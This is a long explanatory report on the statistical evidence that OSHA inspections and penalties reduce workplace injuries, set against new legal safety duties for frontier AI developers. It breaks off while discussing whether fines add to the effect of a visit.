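# Do inspections and penalties change safety practice, and what this implies for AI labs

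## Inspections, fines and the problem of measuring their effect

Governments enforce workplace safety rules by sending inspectors, who record violations, order employers to correct them and often impose fines. In the United States, most of this work falls to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency that dates from 1970, and to state agencies it has approved. Americans have argued ever since about whether OSHA does any good. *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a research project summary, sets out the usual positions: that OSHA destroys jobs without making work much safer, that it saves lives cheaply, or that its inspections do little and waste public money. The argument has lasted partly because the effect of an inspection is hard to measure.

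The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each law defines the term differently. In California and the European Union, such a company now has a legal duty to assess whether its models could contribute to severe harm (by helping someone build a biological weapon, say), to document how it limits that risk, and to tell the authorities about serious incidents. The written account of how it does this is called its safety framework. These duties became enforceable in 2026. They are looser than most workplace rules. An OSHA standard can require a guard on a particular kind of machine, whereas an AI developer largely chooses the measures it must then follow. Enforcement against these companies is too new to have a track record, so evidence about its likely effect has to come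 from other industries. Workplace inspection is one source, and it has been studied in randomised trials.

### An OSHA case from start to finish

A metalworking shop with 20 employees and a press that has no guard over its moving parts may never be inspected. OSHA's fact sheet on inspections ranks the reasons for a visit. Imminent danger of death or serious harm comes first, followed by severe injuries. Employers must report a death within 8 hours, and an amputation, a hospital admission or the loss of an eye within 24. Below these are complaints from workers, referrals from other agencies or the press, planned visits to hazardous industries or high-injury sites, and follow-ups on earlier violations. For a lesser complaint, OSHA may telephone the employer, who has five working days to answer in writing. A good answer usually ends the matter without a visit.

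More than half of federal inspections are unplanned. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) reports 16,527 planned inspections and 19,293 unplanned ones for fiscal 2015. Complaints led to 9,037 of the unplanned inspections, referrals to 4,705, and fatal or catastrophic accidents to 912.

The inspector normally arrives without warning, though the employer can insist on a warrant. After explaining why OSHA picked the shop, the inspector walks through it with someone from management and the workers' representative, if they have one. The inspector also talks privately to some employees and reads the injury records. If the inspector notices the press and the owner fits a guard that same afternoon, OSHA treats this as a sign of good faith, but the law still requires a citation. The visit ends with a meeting about the findings and the employer's options.

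According to OSHA's booklet for employers (2024), the inspector then reports to the OSHA area director. If there is a violation, OSHA issues a citation, and it has six months from the violation to do so. The citation describes the violation and gives a date for correcting it and any proposed fine. The employer has to post a copy near the press, where the workers can see it. An unguarded press would probably count as a "serious" violation, which means that the hazard has a substantial probability of causing death or serious physical harm, and that the employer knew about it or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A violation is "wilful" if the employer intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety, and "repeated" if the employer already has a final citation from the past five years for much the same hazard.

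The fine depends heavily on that label. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026) puts the maximum at $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. These are still the 2025 amounts, because a government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price index used for the yearly adjustment. For a serious violation, OSHA sets a starting figure between $7,093 and $16,550, based on how severe and how probable the injury is, and then applies reductions. An employer with up to 25 workers can get 70% off for size alone, which would bring our shop's fine down from $16,550 to $4,965.

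The employer can then negotiate by asking for an informal conference with the area director. In fiscal 2015, 65% of inspections with a citation led to an informal or expedited settlement, and an informal settlement cut the penalty by about 41% on average, according to *We are a small agency with a very large mission* in the trade magazine ISHN. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports that the average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal 2025.

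An employer who accepts the citation pays the fine, corrects the hazard by the deadline and sends OSHA proof of the correction. OSHA can fine an employer who fails to correct the hazard in time up to $16,550 a day, generally for at most 30 days. The shop that was first fined $5,000 over its press could therefore owe almost $500,000.

An employer has 15 working days to contest the citation, the fine or the deadline for fixing the hazard in writing. The case then goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent agency, where a judge holds a hearing. Either side can ask the commissioners to review the judge's decision and can then go to a federal appeals court. A contest in good faith suspends both the fine and the duty to fix the hazard, so the employer can lawfully leave the hazard in place while the case runs. Workers can contest only the deadline, and doing so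 does not suspend the fine or the duty to fix the hazard.

### Deterrence and the expected penalty

Specific deterrence occurs when an inspection or penalty changes the conduct of the firm that received it. For example, the owner puts a guard on the press and perhaps checks the other machines. General deterrence occurs when the threat or news of enforcement changes the conduct of other firms, as when a competitor hears about the fine and buys a guard before an inspector visits.

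The standard economic account of both goes back to Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of environmental enforcement, gives the version for firms. A firm that maximises profit and is indifferent to risk will comply only if

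c ≤ p × F

where c is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the authorities catch and penalise a violation, and F is the size of the penalty. The product p × F is the expected penalty. Firms differ in their costs, so the share of an industry that complies is the share for which c is no higher than p × F.

A firm that is indifferent to risk considers only the chance of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine, so a 1% chance of a $12,471 fine deters it as much as a 10% chance of a $1,247 one. A firm that dislikes risk is deterred more by the rare, large fine. Becker showed that, because inspectors cost money and fines cost almost nothing, the cheapest way for a government to deter either type is to catch very few offenders and fine them very heavily. Governments don't do this. One good reason, which Heyes stresses, is that inspectors make mistakes, so a firm that obeyed the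 rules will sometimes receive a very large fine.

Now the press. Suppose that a guard costs $10,000, that the yearly chance of an inspection is 1%, and that the fine is $12,471, which became the maximum for a serious violation in August 2016, according to the lawyer Huggett, in *OSHA Penalties Increase by 78.156% Effective August 1, 2016*. Then

p × F = 0.01 × $12,471 ≈ $125

and the guard costs 80 times as much as the expected penalty. This is a little unfair to OSHA, because the shop buys the guard once and runs the risk of inspection every year. Spread over a ten-year life at 5% interest, the guard costs about $1,295 a year. That is still ten times $125. Adding in the chance that OSHA forces the shop to buy the guard anyway brings the yearly expected cost of waiting to $225 at most.

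For an average workplace, 1% is a reasonable figure for the yearly chance of inspection. Li and Singleton's counts come to roughly 79,000 federal and state inspections a year, and OSHA puts the number of worksites under its jurisdiction at about 7 million. Coverage has since got worse. In 2026 the AFL-CIO, the American federation of trade unions, estimated that OSHA has enough inspectors to reach each workplace once every 191 years, as cited in Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. At that rate, the average serious penalty translates to an expected penalty of about $25 a year.

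The average covers a wide range, though. Between August 2010 and September 2011, OSHA inspected 16% of the workplaces on its lists of high-injury sites. A 16% chance of a $12,471 fine is an expected cost of about $2,000, which would justify the guard. At the average fine of $4,678, the expected cost falls to about $750, which would be too little to justify it.

By this calculation, most firms should leave the press as it is and risk a fine. Yet Weil (1996), in *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why is Compliance So Good?*, looked at whether individual workplaces met specific standards and concluded that OSHA had large effects on compliance despite its limited resources. Environmental economists call the same puzzle the Harrington paradox, in which firms seem to obey pollution rules although inspections are infrequent and fines are rare and small. According to *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, Harrington's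 own explanation is that regulators treat firms based on their past record. A firm that is caught once then faces closer attention afterwards as well as the fine. OSHA's tenfold higher maximum fine for repeated violations would work in this way.

Some of the paradox may come from miscounting compliance. Heyes warns that a firm usually counts as compliant unless someone has established a violation, and cites a 1979 government study in which only 3% of the pollution sources recorded as meeting US air standards actually met them.

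Another possible explanation is that the guard's net cost is well under $10,000, because it prevents injuries that would cost the employer money. Levine's 2012 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, cites a survey in which most executives put the indirect costs of an injury, such as lost production and training a replacement, at $2 to $5 for every $1 of direct cost. But if the guard saves that much, a profit-maximising owner should have bought it already, unless the owner didn't know about the danger or hadn't been thinking about it. Levine allows that inspections may work partly by supplying information and raising awareness, neither of which appears in Becker's formula.

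Mendeloff and Gray (2005) made this testable. If employers fix only what the inspector cited, a citation for a missing machine guard should reduce injuries from getting caught in machines but not other injuries. If an inspection prompts a broader effort to comply, injuries from other kinds of violation should fall too.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether injuries fell because of the inspection. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones doesn't show this, because inspectors go to the more dangerous workplaces, a problem called selection bias. Suppose each dangerous plant has 10 injuries a year and each safe plant has 4, inspectors visit only the dangerous plants, and each visit prevents one injury. The inspected plants would then have 9 injuries each and the uninspected plants 4, which would make it look as if inspections more than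 double injuries.

Comparing each plant with its own past removes that error but introduces another, because accidents are partly luck and inspectors tend to visit after bad luck. Suppose 100 equally safe plants each have an even chance of 4 or 8 injuries in any year, regardless of the year before. Inspectors visit the 50 plants that have just had 8, and the visits have no effect. Those plants will still average about 6 injuries the next year, a 25% fall that could be mistaken for an effect of the inspections.

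| Invented example | Average injuries in year 1 | Average injuries in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 plants inspected after year 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 50 plants not inspected | 4 | 6 |

In the second year, about half the plants in each group have 4 injuries each and the rest have 8, so both groups average 6. Injuries at the inspected plants have fallen by 25%, even though the inspections had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Using the uninspected plants as a comparison makes the error larger. Their average rose by 2 while the inspected plants' average fell by 2, so each inspection now appears to prevent 4 injuries.

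Published studies have run into both problems. Cooke and Gautschi found in 1981 that citations cut the days lost to injury by 23% in plants with more than 200 workers, but Li and Singleton suspect that much of this was regression to the mean. Other early researchers compared plants inspected early in the year with plants inspected late, reasoning that the first group had more time to improve, and mostly found no effect. That method probably understates the effect, because the plants inspected early already had higher accident rates. Levine found a similar problem with OSHA's scheme for exemplary employers. Members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but employers need a below-average rate to join.

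### Three designs that do better

Random assignment deals with both problems. If a lottery decides which plants are inspected, bad management and recent bad luck are about equally common among inspected and uninspected plants, so any later difference in injuries that is larger than chance would produce comes from the inspections. Inspectorates have run such lotteries for their own reasons. California's Cal/OSHA picked workplaces in dangerous industries at random from 1996 to 2006, which let Levine and two colleagues compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones. Federal OSHA had more high-injury sites on its list than it could visit, so it allocated some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that lottery on a much larger scale.

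When a lottery decides which workplaces to inspect, inspectors never reach some of those selected, and some of the others get a visit anyway after a complaint. Researchers therefore often compare all the selected workplaces with all the others, whether or not an inspector came, and call the result the intention-to-treat effect. It understates the effect of an actual visit. If selection raises the chance of a visit from 10% to 60%, and selected workplaces have 0.5 fewer injuries on average, then each extra visit prevented about one injury (0.5 fewer injuries ÷ 0.5 extra visits per workplace).

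Regression discontinuity needs no lottery, only a cutoff. In one round of its targeting programme, OSHA put a workplace on its primary inspection list if its rate of injuries leading to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer was above 15 per 100 full-time workers. A plant at 15.1 is hardly different from a plant at 14.9, and both have just had much the same bad year, so regression to the mean should affect them equally. Across the rounds they studied, Li and Singleton found that crossing the line raised the chance of an inspection under the programme by 22.7 percentage points. They then divided the jump in later injury rates at the line by the jump in inspections:

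effect of an inspection = (change in injury rate at the cutoff) ÷ (change in inspection probability at the cutoff)

This method works only if employers cannot adjust their reported injury rates to fall below the cutoff, and here they reported their injuries before OSHA had set it. However, the result applies only to plants near the cutoff. A plant with an injury rate of 3 might respond quite differently.

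The last design is the before-and-after comparison with controls. If injuries fall from 10 to 8 at inspected plants and from 10 to 9 at similar uninspected ones, the researcher credits the inspections with preventing one injury and attributes the rest of the fall to industry-wide changes. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the inspections. As the 100 imaginary plants show, that assumption can be badly wrong when one group has just had a terrible year. This design is the weakest of the three on its own, but it is much stronger when a lottery decides which firms are inspected, as in the Californian study. The researchers there matched each inspected firm with a control firm from the same industry and region, and took the one closest in size where they had a choice.

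When these designs compare inspected plants with uninspected ones, they measure only specific deterrence. The uninspected plants face the same threat of inspection, so if that threat had already persuaded both groups to guard their presses, the comparison would miss the benefit completely. Levine made this point to Congress about the Californian study. Measuring general deterrence requires a policy that happens to change what other firms see. For example, Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's cutoff rule for issuing press releases about violators to study what happened at other workplaces.

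## What an inspection does to the workplace inspected

Injuries at dangerous American workplaces seem to fall by roughly 5 to 10% in the few years after an inspection. That estimate comes mainly from two programs, California's and federal OSHA's, that used lotteries to choose which workplaces to inspect. Both results need careful reading. California's control group was not chosen by lottery, and the published federal effect is three times the figure from the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance.

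### California's random inspections

Levine, an economist at Berkeley, did the Californian study with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. They looked only at single-site firms with at least 10 employees in industries with high injury rates. The average firm had 34 workers. They counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees' medical bills and lost wages. They didn't use the injury log that OSHA makes each firm keep, because an inspector who finds gaps in a log will order the firm to keep a better one, and injuries then appear to rise.

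After a random inspection, a firm's annual injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the control firms, and the cost of its injury claims fell by 26%. If inspections had no effect, a difference in injuries this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a difference in costs this large less than 1% of the time. The average claim therefore cost about 18% less, so the inspections must have made the remaining injuries less severe or prevented mostly expensive ones.

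Cal/OSHA picked the 409 inspected firms at random, but the researchers chose the 409 controls by matching, because they didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names and so couldn't compare the selected firms with those passed over. The study's abstract describes the controls as eligible but not chosen. The Labor Department's reviewers of Levine's study thought a few controls might have been chosen and then skipped, because inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. They therefore classed the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence as moderate. Levine told Congress that only the luck of a coin flip separated the two groups, which is too strong. Still, the reviewers accepted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, and imperfect matching alone seems unlikely to explain a 26% fall in costs.

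The study is also the usual source for the claim that inspections don't destroy jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could be due to chance. Levine's growth estimates have 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Outcome at inspected firms, relative to controls | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
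|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The data make an employment loss of more than half a percent unlikely, which is quite reassuring. The sales result is much less reassuring, because inspections could have reduced these firms' sales by 8% without the study detecting it.

An average of zero can also hide gains at some plants and losses at others. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after a surprise inspection with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Employment grew by about 5% at plants with small fines. At plants with large fines, employment shrank by about 1% and closures rose by 70%.

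Levine also put a value on the Californian inspections, which depends heavily on whether injury costs fell by 26% or only by 9.4%, as the number of injuries did. He estimated that injuries cost the average firm in the sample and its workers about $183,000 a year in medical bills and lost earnings. A 26% fall saves about $47,000 a year, or roughly $230,000 over five years. If costs fell by only 9.4%, the five-year saving would be about $86,000.

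His national total is even less certain. Levine multiplied the $230,000 by the number of all federal and state inspections to get an estimate of up to $22 billion a year, but about half of those inspections follow complaints or accidents and might have quite different effects. Toffel put the national figure at roughly $6 billion in remarks that Capital & Main published. Neither total deserves much weight, because Levine and Toffel worked on the same study and their figures differ by a factor of almost four.

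### The federal lottery

Federal OSHA ran a scheme called Site-Specific Targeting from 1999 to 2014. According to Johnson and colleagues, OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries, each with at least 40 employees, and ranked them by injury rate. The worst 3,500 or so went on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Each of OSHA's 81 area offices then estimated how many workplaces on its list it could visit, and a computer picked that many from the list at random. Offices turned to the secondary list only after finishing the primary one.

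Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 for American private employers. These figures count only injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer.

This design fixes the main weakness of the Californian study, because the researchers knew which workplaces had been entered in each draw but not chosen. They excluded offices that had visited nearly all or almost none of the workplaces on their list, since those had no real lottery. That left 13,251 workplaces from the 2001 to 2010 lists. Some entered more than one draw, so the data contain 6,977 cases in which the computer chose a workplace and 9,164 in which it did not.

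In July 2015, the researchers also published a plan that named the outcome they would study and the statistical model they would use. To choose the model, they hid from themselves which workplaces OSHA had really selected, assigned sham inspections at random 500 times, and picked the model that most reliably found that the sham inspections had no effect. Choosing the model this way matters because a researcher who can try many models on the real data will usually find one that gives an interesting answer. The researchers later corrected some mistakes in the plan and posted an updated version in January 2016.

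The main outcome was serious injuries, meaning those that keep someone off work for at least a day. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that funded the study, reports that in the planned analysis, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the following three years. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up 7% of the time. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%, and Arnold Ventures called the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The workplaces' sales, employment and survival showed no significant change, as in California.

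Johnson and colleagues report a much more impressive number in the published paper, where each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Most of the difference from the funder's summary is arithmetic, although someone who read only that summary and the paper's abstract might suspect that the researchers had gone looking for a better result.

### How 3% becomes 9%

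The 3% is an intention-to-treat effect, and inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces within four years. Being chosen without a visit should have made no difference, because OSHA didn't tell anyone they were on the list until the inspector arrived. The whole fall must then have come from the 80%:

3% ÷ 0.80 ≈ 4%

Arnold Ventures puts this at 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. That figure is still too low if inspections prevent injuries, because within the next three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the draw. Those visits would have made the control group safer and reduced the measured difference between the groups.

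The appendix to the published paper has the numbers needed to correct for this, with one more year of data. Over five years, the chosen workplaces averaged 0.178 fewer serious injuries a year than the controls, which averaged 4.62. That is a fall of 3.8%, close to the planned estimate. In total,

0.178 × 5 = 0.89 fewer serious injuries per chosen workplace

By the end of that period, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces under the programme and 28% of the controls. Imagine 100 workplaces in each group. The chosen group had 50 more visits and about 89 fewer serious injuries, so each extra visit prevented almost two:

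0.89 ÷ (0.78 − 0.28) ≈ 1.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection

The same division turns the 3.8% into 7.7%, so the visits to controls account for most of the gap between 4% and 9%. The paper's figure is still higher, at 2.4 injuries compared with 1.8 by this method. Arnold Ventures notes that visits to controls are hard to adjust for because they tend to come later, so their effects come at different times. The remaining 0.6 of an injury probably depends on how the researchers' model handles that timing, so a cautious reader could use 1.8.

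None of this makes the evidence stronger, because dividing by 0.5 doubles both the estimate and its margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.178 runs from 0.02 to 0.34, and if the published 2.4 is proportionally as uncertain, its interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.5 injuries. The result of this five-year calculation just passes the 5% significance threshold that the planned one just missed, but that small difference shouldn't matter much. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers changed their method. It was slightly larger when they dropped workplaces that OSHA had cited for poor injury records, which is mildly encouraging because sloppy or dishonest records are an obvious worry.

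Under either of these figures, the estimated benefit of an inspection is many times its cost to OSHA, so the choice between them may matter little to a government deciding whether to fund inspections. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) quotes the paper's estimate that each inspection brings a social benefit of roughly $125,000, about 35 times what it costs OSHA. At the researchers' value of $53,529 per serious injury, preventing even the 0.8 injuries in the funder's summary would be worth about $43,000, or more than 12 times the $3,400 cost of a visit. Neither ratio includes what employers spend on fixing the hazards, which none of these studies measured and which could easily be several times OSHA's own cost.

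### Workplaces just above the cutoff

Li and Singleton studied the same federal programme using the cutoff for its primary list instead of its lottery. Their data cover 61,702 workplaces, with pairs of injury reports four years apart. The earlier report determined whether the workplace made the list, and the later one recorded its injuries in the first calendar year after that round of inspections ended.

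An inspection prevented an estimated 1.6 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, or 1.8 after adjusting for industry, state, year and union activity. The estimate is the drop in injuries at the cutoff divided by the 22.7-percentage-point jump in the chance of an inspection. It counts the broader category of injuries that OSHA used for its list, which includes cases in which the worker stayed on the job with lighter duties. Workplaces near the cutoff had about 8 such injuries per 100 workers in the later year, so the estimated reduction is about 20%.

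That is double the lottery's estimate, but much less certain. Only about one workplace in four or five was inspected because it had crossed the cutoff, so the measured drop there was only about 0.4 injuries per 100 workers. Dividing by that share, 0.227, gives the effect of an inspection, but it multiplies the noise as well as the drop by more than four. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.65 when Li and Singleton varied how wide a band of workplaces they used and how they fitted the curves. They also had to link injury reports to inspection records by name and address, and may have missed about 17% of the inspections. Correcting for that would lower the estimate from 1.6 to about 1.3.

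Li and Singleton found no significant fall in the total number of recorded injuries, or in injuries that kept people off work. The second result is awkward because the lottery study measured time off work. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections made some injuries milder, so that a worker who would have needed lighter duties needed only medical treatment. Employers could also produce this pattern by recording injuries differently, though Li and Singleton give several reasons to doubt this. Or the data may be too noisy to show an effect on every measure. All the estimates were in the right direction.

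In the abstract of the published version (2019), Li and Singleton write that the effects were "most evident in manufacturing and less evident in health services". This is true, but the averages give it little support. An inspection prevented an estimated 1.05 injuries per 100 workers in manufacturing and 0.12 in other industries, while injuries in health services rose by an estimated 0.63. None of these figures is statistically significant. The manufacturing estimate was 1.26 in an earlier draft, which suggests how easily it changes. All three published estimates are also well below the overall estimate of 1.8 injuries prevented, which is odd because an overall effect normally falls within the range of the effects for its parts. The method selects a new band of workplaces for each calculation, which may be why.

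The full spread of injury rates supports the claim better. Inspections made low rates more common among manufacturers, and most of those differences were significant, while none were in health services. Across all industries, an inspection raised the share of workplaces with none of these injuries by about 11 percentage points. Most of the commonly cited violations in this sample were factory hazards, so it would make sense if OSHA's rules reduced injuries more in a machine shop than in a nursing home.

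Li and Singleton also checked for the effect where it should not exist. OSHA had collected injury reports for 1996 but never used them to choose workplaces, and it collected reports in some states that took no part in the programme. Injuries did not drop significantly at the cutoff in either case. Johnson and colleagues later ran their own version of the comparison and found that serious injuries fell by about 22% the following year. They suggest that this estimate is larger than their lottery estimate because it covers only workplaces near the cutoff and only one year. Their result makes it less likely that Li and Singleton made a calculation error, but it adds little independent evidence because it comes from the same programme and much of the same data.

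### Null results and reviews

The Labor Department ran its own trial of the federal programme and found no significant effect on injuries or on the chance that a later inspector would find a violation. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reports that the department randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to three groups. Worksites in one group got a letter warning that their injury rates were high, those in another got the letter and an inspection, and the controls got neither. The department sent the letters and carried out the inspections in 2011, and the researchers followed the worksites until 2015. A separate comparison around the programme's cutoffs also found no significant effect.

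This result does little to undermine the earlier findings, because Peto and colleagues could rule out only a fall in injuries of more than 40%. The lottery's 9% and Li and Singleton's 20% are well within that limit, and Peto and colleagues say they could neither confirm nor refute earlier findings. For the worksites with the highest injury rates, every estimate pointed towards fewer injuries after an inspection. Their cutoff comparison also used only one year of survey data, from 2007, which is probably too little for this method. When Li and Singleton restricted their own sample to that year, their effect disappeared too.

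Older studies had mixed results. The Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, graded 27 studies of OSHA in its *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis*. It rated none of them as high-quality causal evidence and only five as moderate, one of which was the Californian study. Two others compared early with late inspections. Smith found that early inspections cut the year's injuries by 16% in 1973, but the effect for 1974 was smaller and not statistically significant. McCaffrey found no clear effect for the later 1970s. This method can only detect effects in roughly the first nine months after an inspection, so it would miss any improvement that takes a year to appear.

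In the remaining two studies, Gray and Jones counted the hazards that inspectors cited on successive visits to the same factory. The number fell with each visit, and fell most between the first and second. If injuries follow the same pattern, a factory's first inspection prevents more of them than its fifth. They may not, because a manager can learn what inspectors look for without making the work much safer.

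The broadest review is *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries* by Cochrane, an organisation best known for its systematic reviews of medical treatments. The review covers 23 studies published up to January 2013 and is not restricted to the United States. It concludes that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term. Two of the studies were randomised trials. After a year, one found similar injury rates at inspected and uninspected workplaces, and the other found no difference in physical overload. The evidence for a long-term effect comes from two non-randomised studies with more than three years of follow-up, one of which found a 23% fall in injuries. The reviewers rated all this evidence as low or very low in quality and warned that better studies could easily change their conclusions.

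Six of the 23 studies reported the views of workers or employers. Workers supported enforcement but doubted that inspections achieved much, because they are rare and employers can fix hazards temporarily to fool the inspector. The review also concluded that longer or more frequent inspections probably don't improve compliance, which fits Gray and Jones's finding that the first visit had the largest effect.

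The review predates both Li and Singleton's paper and the federal lottery study. The lottery study is the kind of large randomised trial that the reviewers asked for, and its result is at the lower end of the 3% to 23% range they reported.

### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

| Source | Design | Sample | Effect | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | Random inspections, matched controls | 818 Californian firms, 1996–2006 | 9.4% fewer injuries; 26% lower injury costs | Significant at 5% and 1%; control group not random |
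| Arnold Ventures | Federal lottery, planned analysis | 13,251 workplaces, 2001–2010 | 3% fewer serious injuries among those chosen, over four years | p = 0.07 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Same lottery, effect per inspection | Same workplaces | 9%, or 2.4, fewer serious injuries over five years | About 0.3 to 4.5 injuries, by simple rescaling |
| Li and Singleton | Regression discontinuity | 61,702 workplaces, same federal programme | 1.8 fewer injuries per 100 workers (about 20%) in the following year | 1.1 to 2.65 across methods, before sampling error |
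| Peto and colleagues | Lottery, plus comparison at cutoffs | 2,520 worksites in the lottery | None detected | Rules out only falls above 40% |
| Cochrane | Systematic review | 23 studies up to January 2013 | Fewer injuries after more than three years, no clear effect before | Low to very low quality |

The table contains less independent evidence than it appears to, because four of its rows come from one federal programme and the same three researchers did both the Californian study and the larger federal one. Even so, the two lotteries involved different inspectorates, firm sizes and injury records, and both point to a fall in injuries of about 9% per inspection. Allowing for the weaker result from the planned analysis, 5 to 10% seems a fair estimate, with a small chance that the true effect is close to zero.

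Inspections prevent only a small share of injuries. A typical workplace in the federal lottery would have had about 23 serious injuries over five years without an inspection and about 21 with one. It would still have been far more dangerous than the average American workplace. The same 9% reduction would prevent fewer injuries almost anywhere else, because injury rates are lower, and inspecting an ordinary office might prevent none.

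The evidence conflicts on how long the effect lasts. Levine found signs that the effect in California lasted at least five years, the longest the study could follow it. Li and Singleton found an effect in the first year after the inspection round but none in the second or third. The Cochrane review concluded that the benefit appears only after several years.

Li and Singleton's later estimates are the easiest to discount. They are based on fewer workplaces and have wide margins of error. Some of the workplaces just below the cutoff may also have had inspections by then, as happened to the controls in the lottery. Cochrane's short-term null result comes from a handful of inconsistent studies. The five-year federal figure is a total, so it can't show whether the benefit came early or late.

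The evidence favours an effect that lasts for several years and probably shrinks over that time. A guard on a press should go on preventing injuries for years, but the extra care managers take after a visit may not last. One of the weaker studies in CLEAR's review, by Ko and colleagues, found that inspectors cited more violations the longer it had been since their last visit.

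## Whether citations and fines add to the effect of a visit

Several large studies of American factories found that injuries fall more after inspections that end in a fine than after inspections that don't. But OSHA fines employers for problems it also orders them to fix, so it is hard to tell whether the fine or the repair prevented the injuries. There is even less evidence on whether large fines prevent more injuries than small ones. Most of the evidence comparing enforcement with free advice comes from Washington State.

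### Visits with and without a penalty

Gray and Scholz (1993), in *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. An inspection that imposed a penalty cut injuries at the plant by 22% over the next few years. An earlier version of the paper, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, reports an effect of only about 2% across the whole sample, which makes sense because inspectors penalised about 8% of these plants in a typical year.

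*The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2002) repeated the analysis with data up to 1998 to see whether the effect had lasted. It covered manufacturing plants in the 29 states where federal OSHA does inspections. It related each plant's annual percentage change in injuries to any inspections in that year and the previous three, adjusting for changes in employment and hours worked. It used changes in injuries instead of levels to reduce selection bias. The published version, Gray and Mendeloff (2005), reports somewhat larger effects for the 1980s.

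| Period | Plants | Fall in injuries after a penalty, 2002 version | 2005 version | 2002 version, corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 6,842 | 15% | 19% | 22% |
| 1987–91 | 14,386 | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 1992–98 | 8,161 | 1% (not significant) | 1% (not significant) | about 7% (860 plants) |

The correction in the last column allows for the possibility that inspectors picked plants whose injuries were already getting worse, which would hide part of the benefit. It needs complete injury data, which only 860 plants had in the 1990s, nearly all of them with more than 250 employees.

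Gray and Mendeloff found the decline in nearly every group of plants they looked at but couldn't fully explain it. Part of it comes from how employers classified injuries. Even in 1979–85, penalties had reduced only the injuries that kept people off work, and by 1996 about half of the cases in these figures involved restricted duties instead. That shift accounts for more than a third of the decline, but it doesn't explain why penalties failed to prevent the restricted-duty cases. Li and Singleton later found almost the reverse, so neither study's split between the two kinds of injury deserves much trust. Rising compensation costs may also have made employers more careful before any inspector arrived. The injury rate in manufacturing fell by about 25% in the 1990s, although OSHA was doing over a third fewer inspections.

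Later data showed a large effect again. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, linked compensation claims to inspection records for single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19 to 24% a year in the following two years. The researchers found no such effect from inspections without penalties, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. They suggest that inspections had become more effective since the 1990s. Some of the difference from the earlier results may come from studying different factories, because plants with at least 250 employees supplied more than half of Gray and Mendeloff's final sample. But that can't explain all of it, because Gray and Mendeloff also found no effect in the 1990s at plants with under 100 employees.

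Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened almost 12,000 references and kept 43 studies for *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*. They sorted the studies into nine groups and found strong evidence in three, including that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. For inspections without penalties, they found moderate to limited evidence of no effect.

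Calling this evidence "strong" seems generous. Wayne Gray co-wrote all the factory studies described above, so they might share a bias, and their agreement counts for less. None of these penalty studies is among the five that the US Department of Labor's *Research Synthesis* (2014) rated as moderate causal evidence. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect of fines uncertain.

### The finding or the fine

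Suppose an inspector visits 100 metalworking shops that each have 10 injuries a year. At 60 of them, the inspector finds an unguarded press, orders a guard and imposes a fine. The inspector finds nothing wrong at the other 40. Each guard prevents two injuries a year, and the fines have no effect. Injuries then fall by 20% at the fined shops and don't change at the others, so comparing the two groups would make it look as if inspections work only when they end in a fine.

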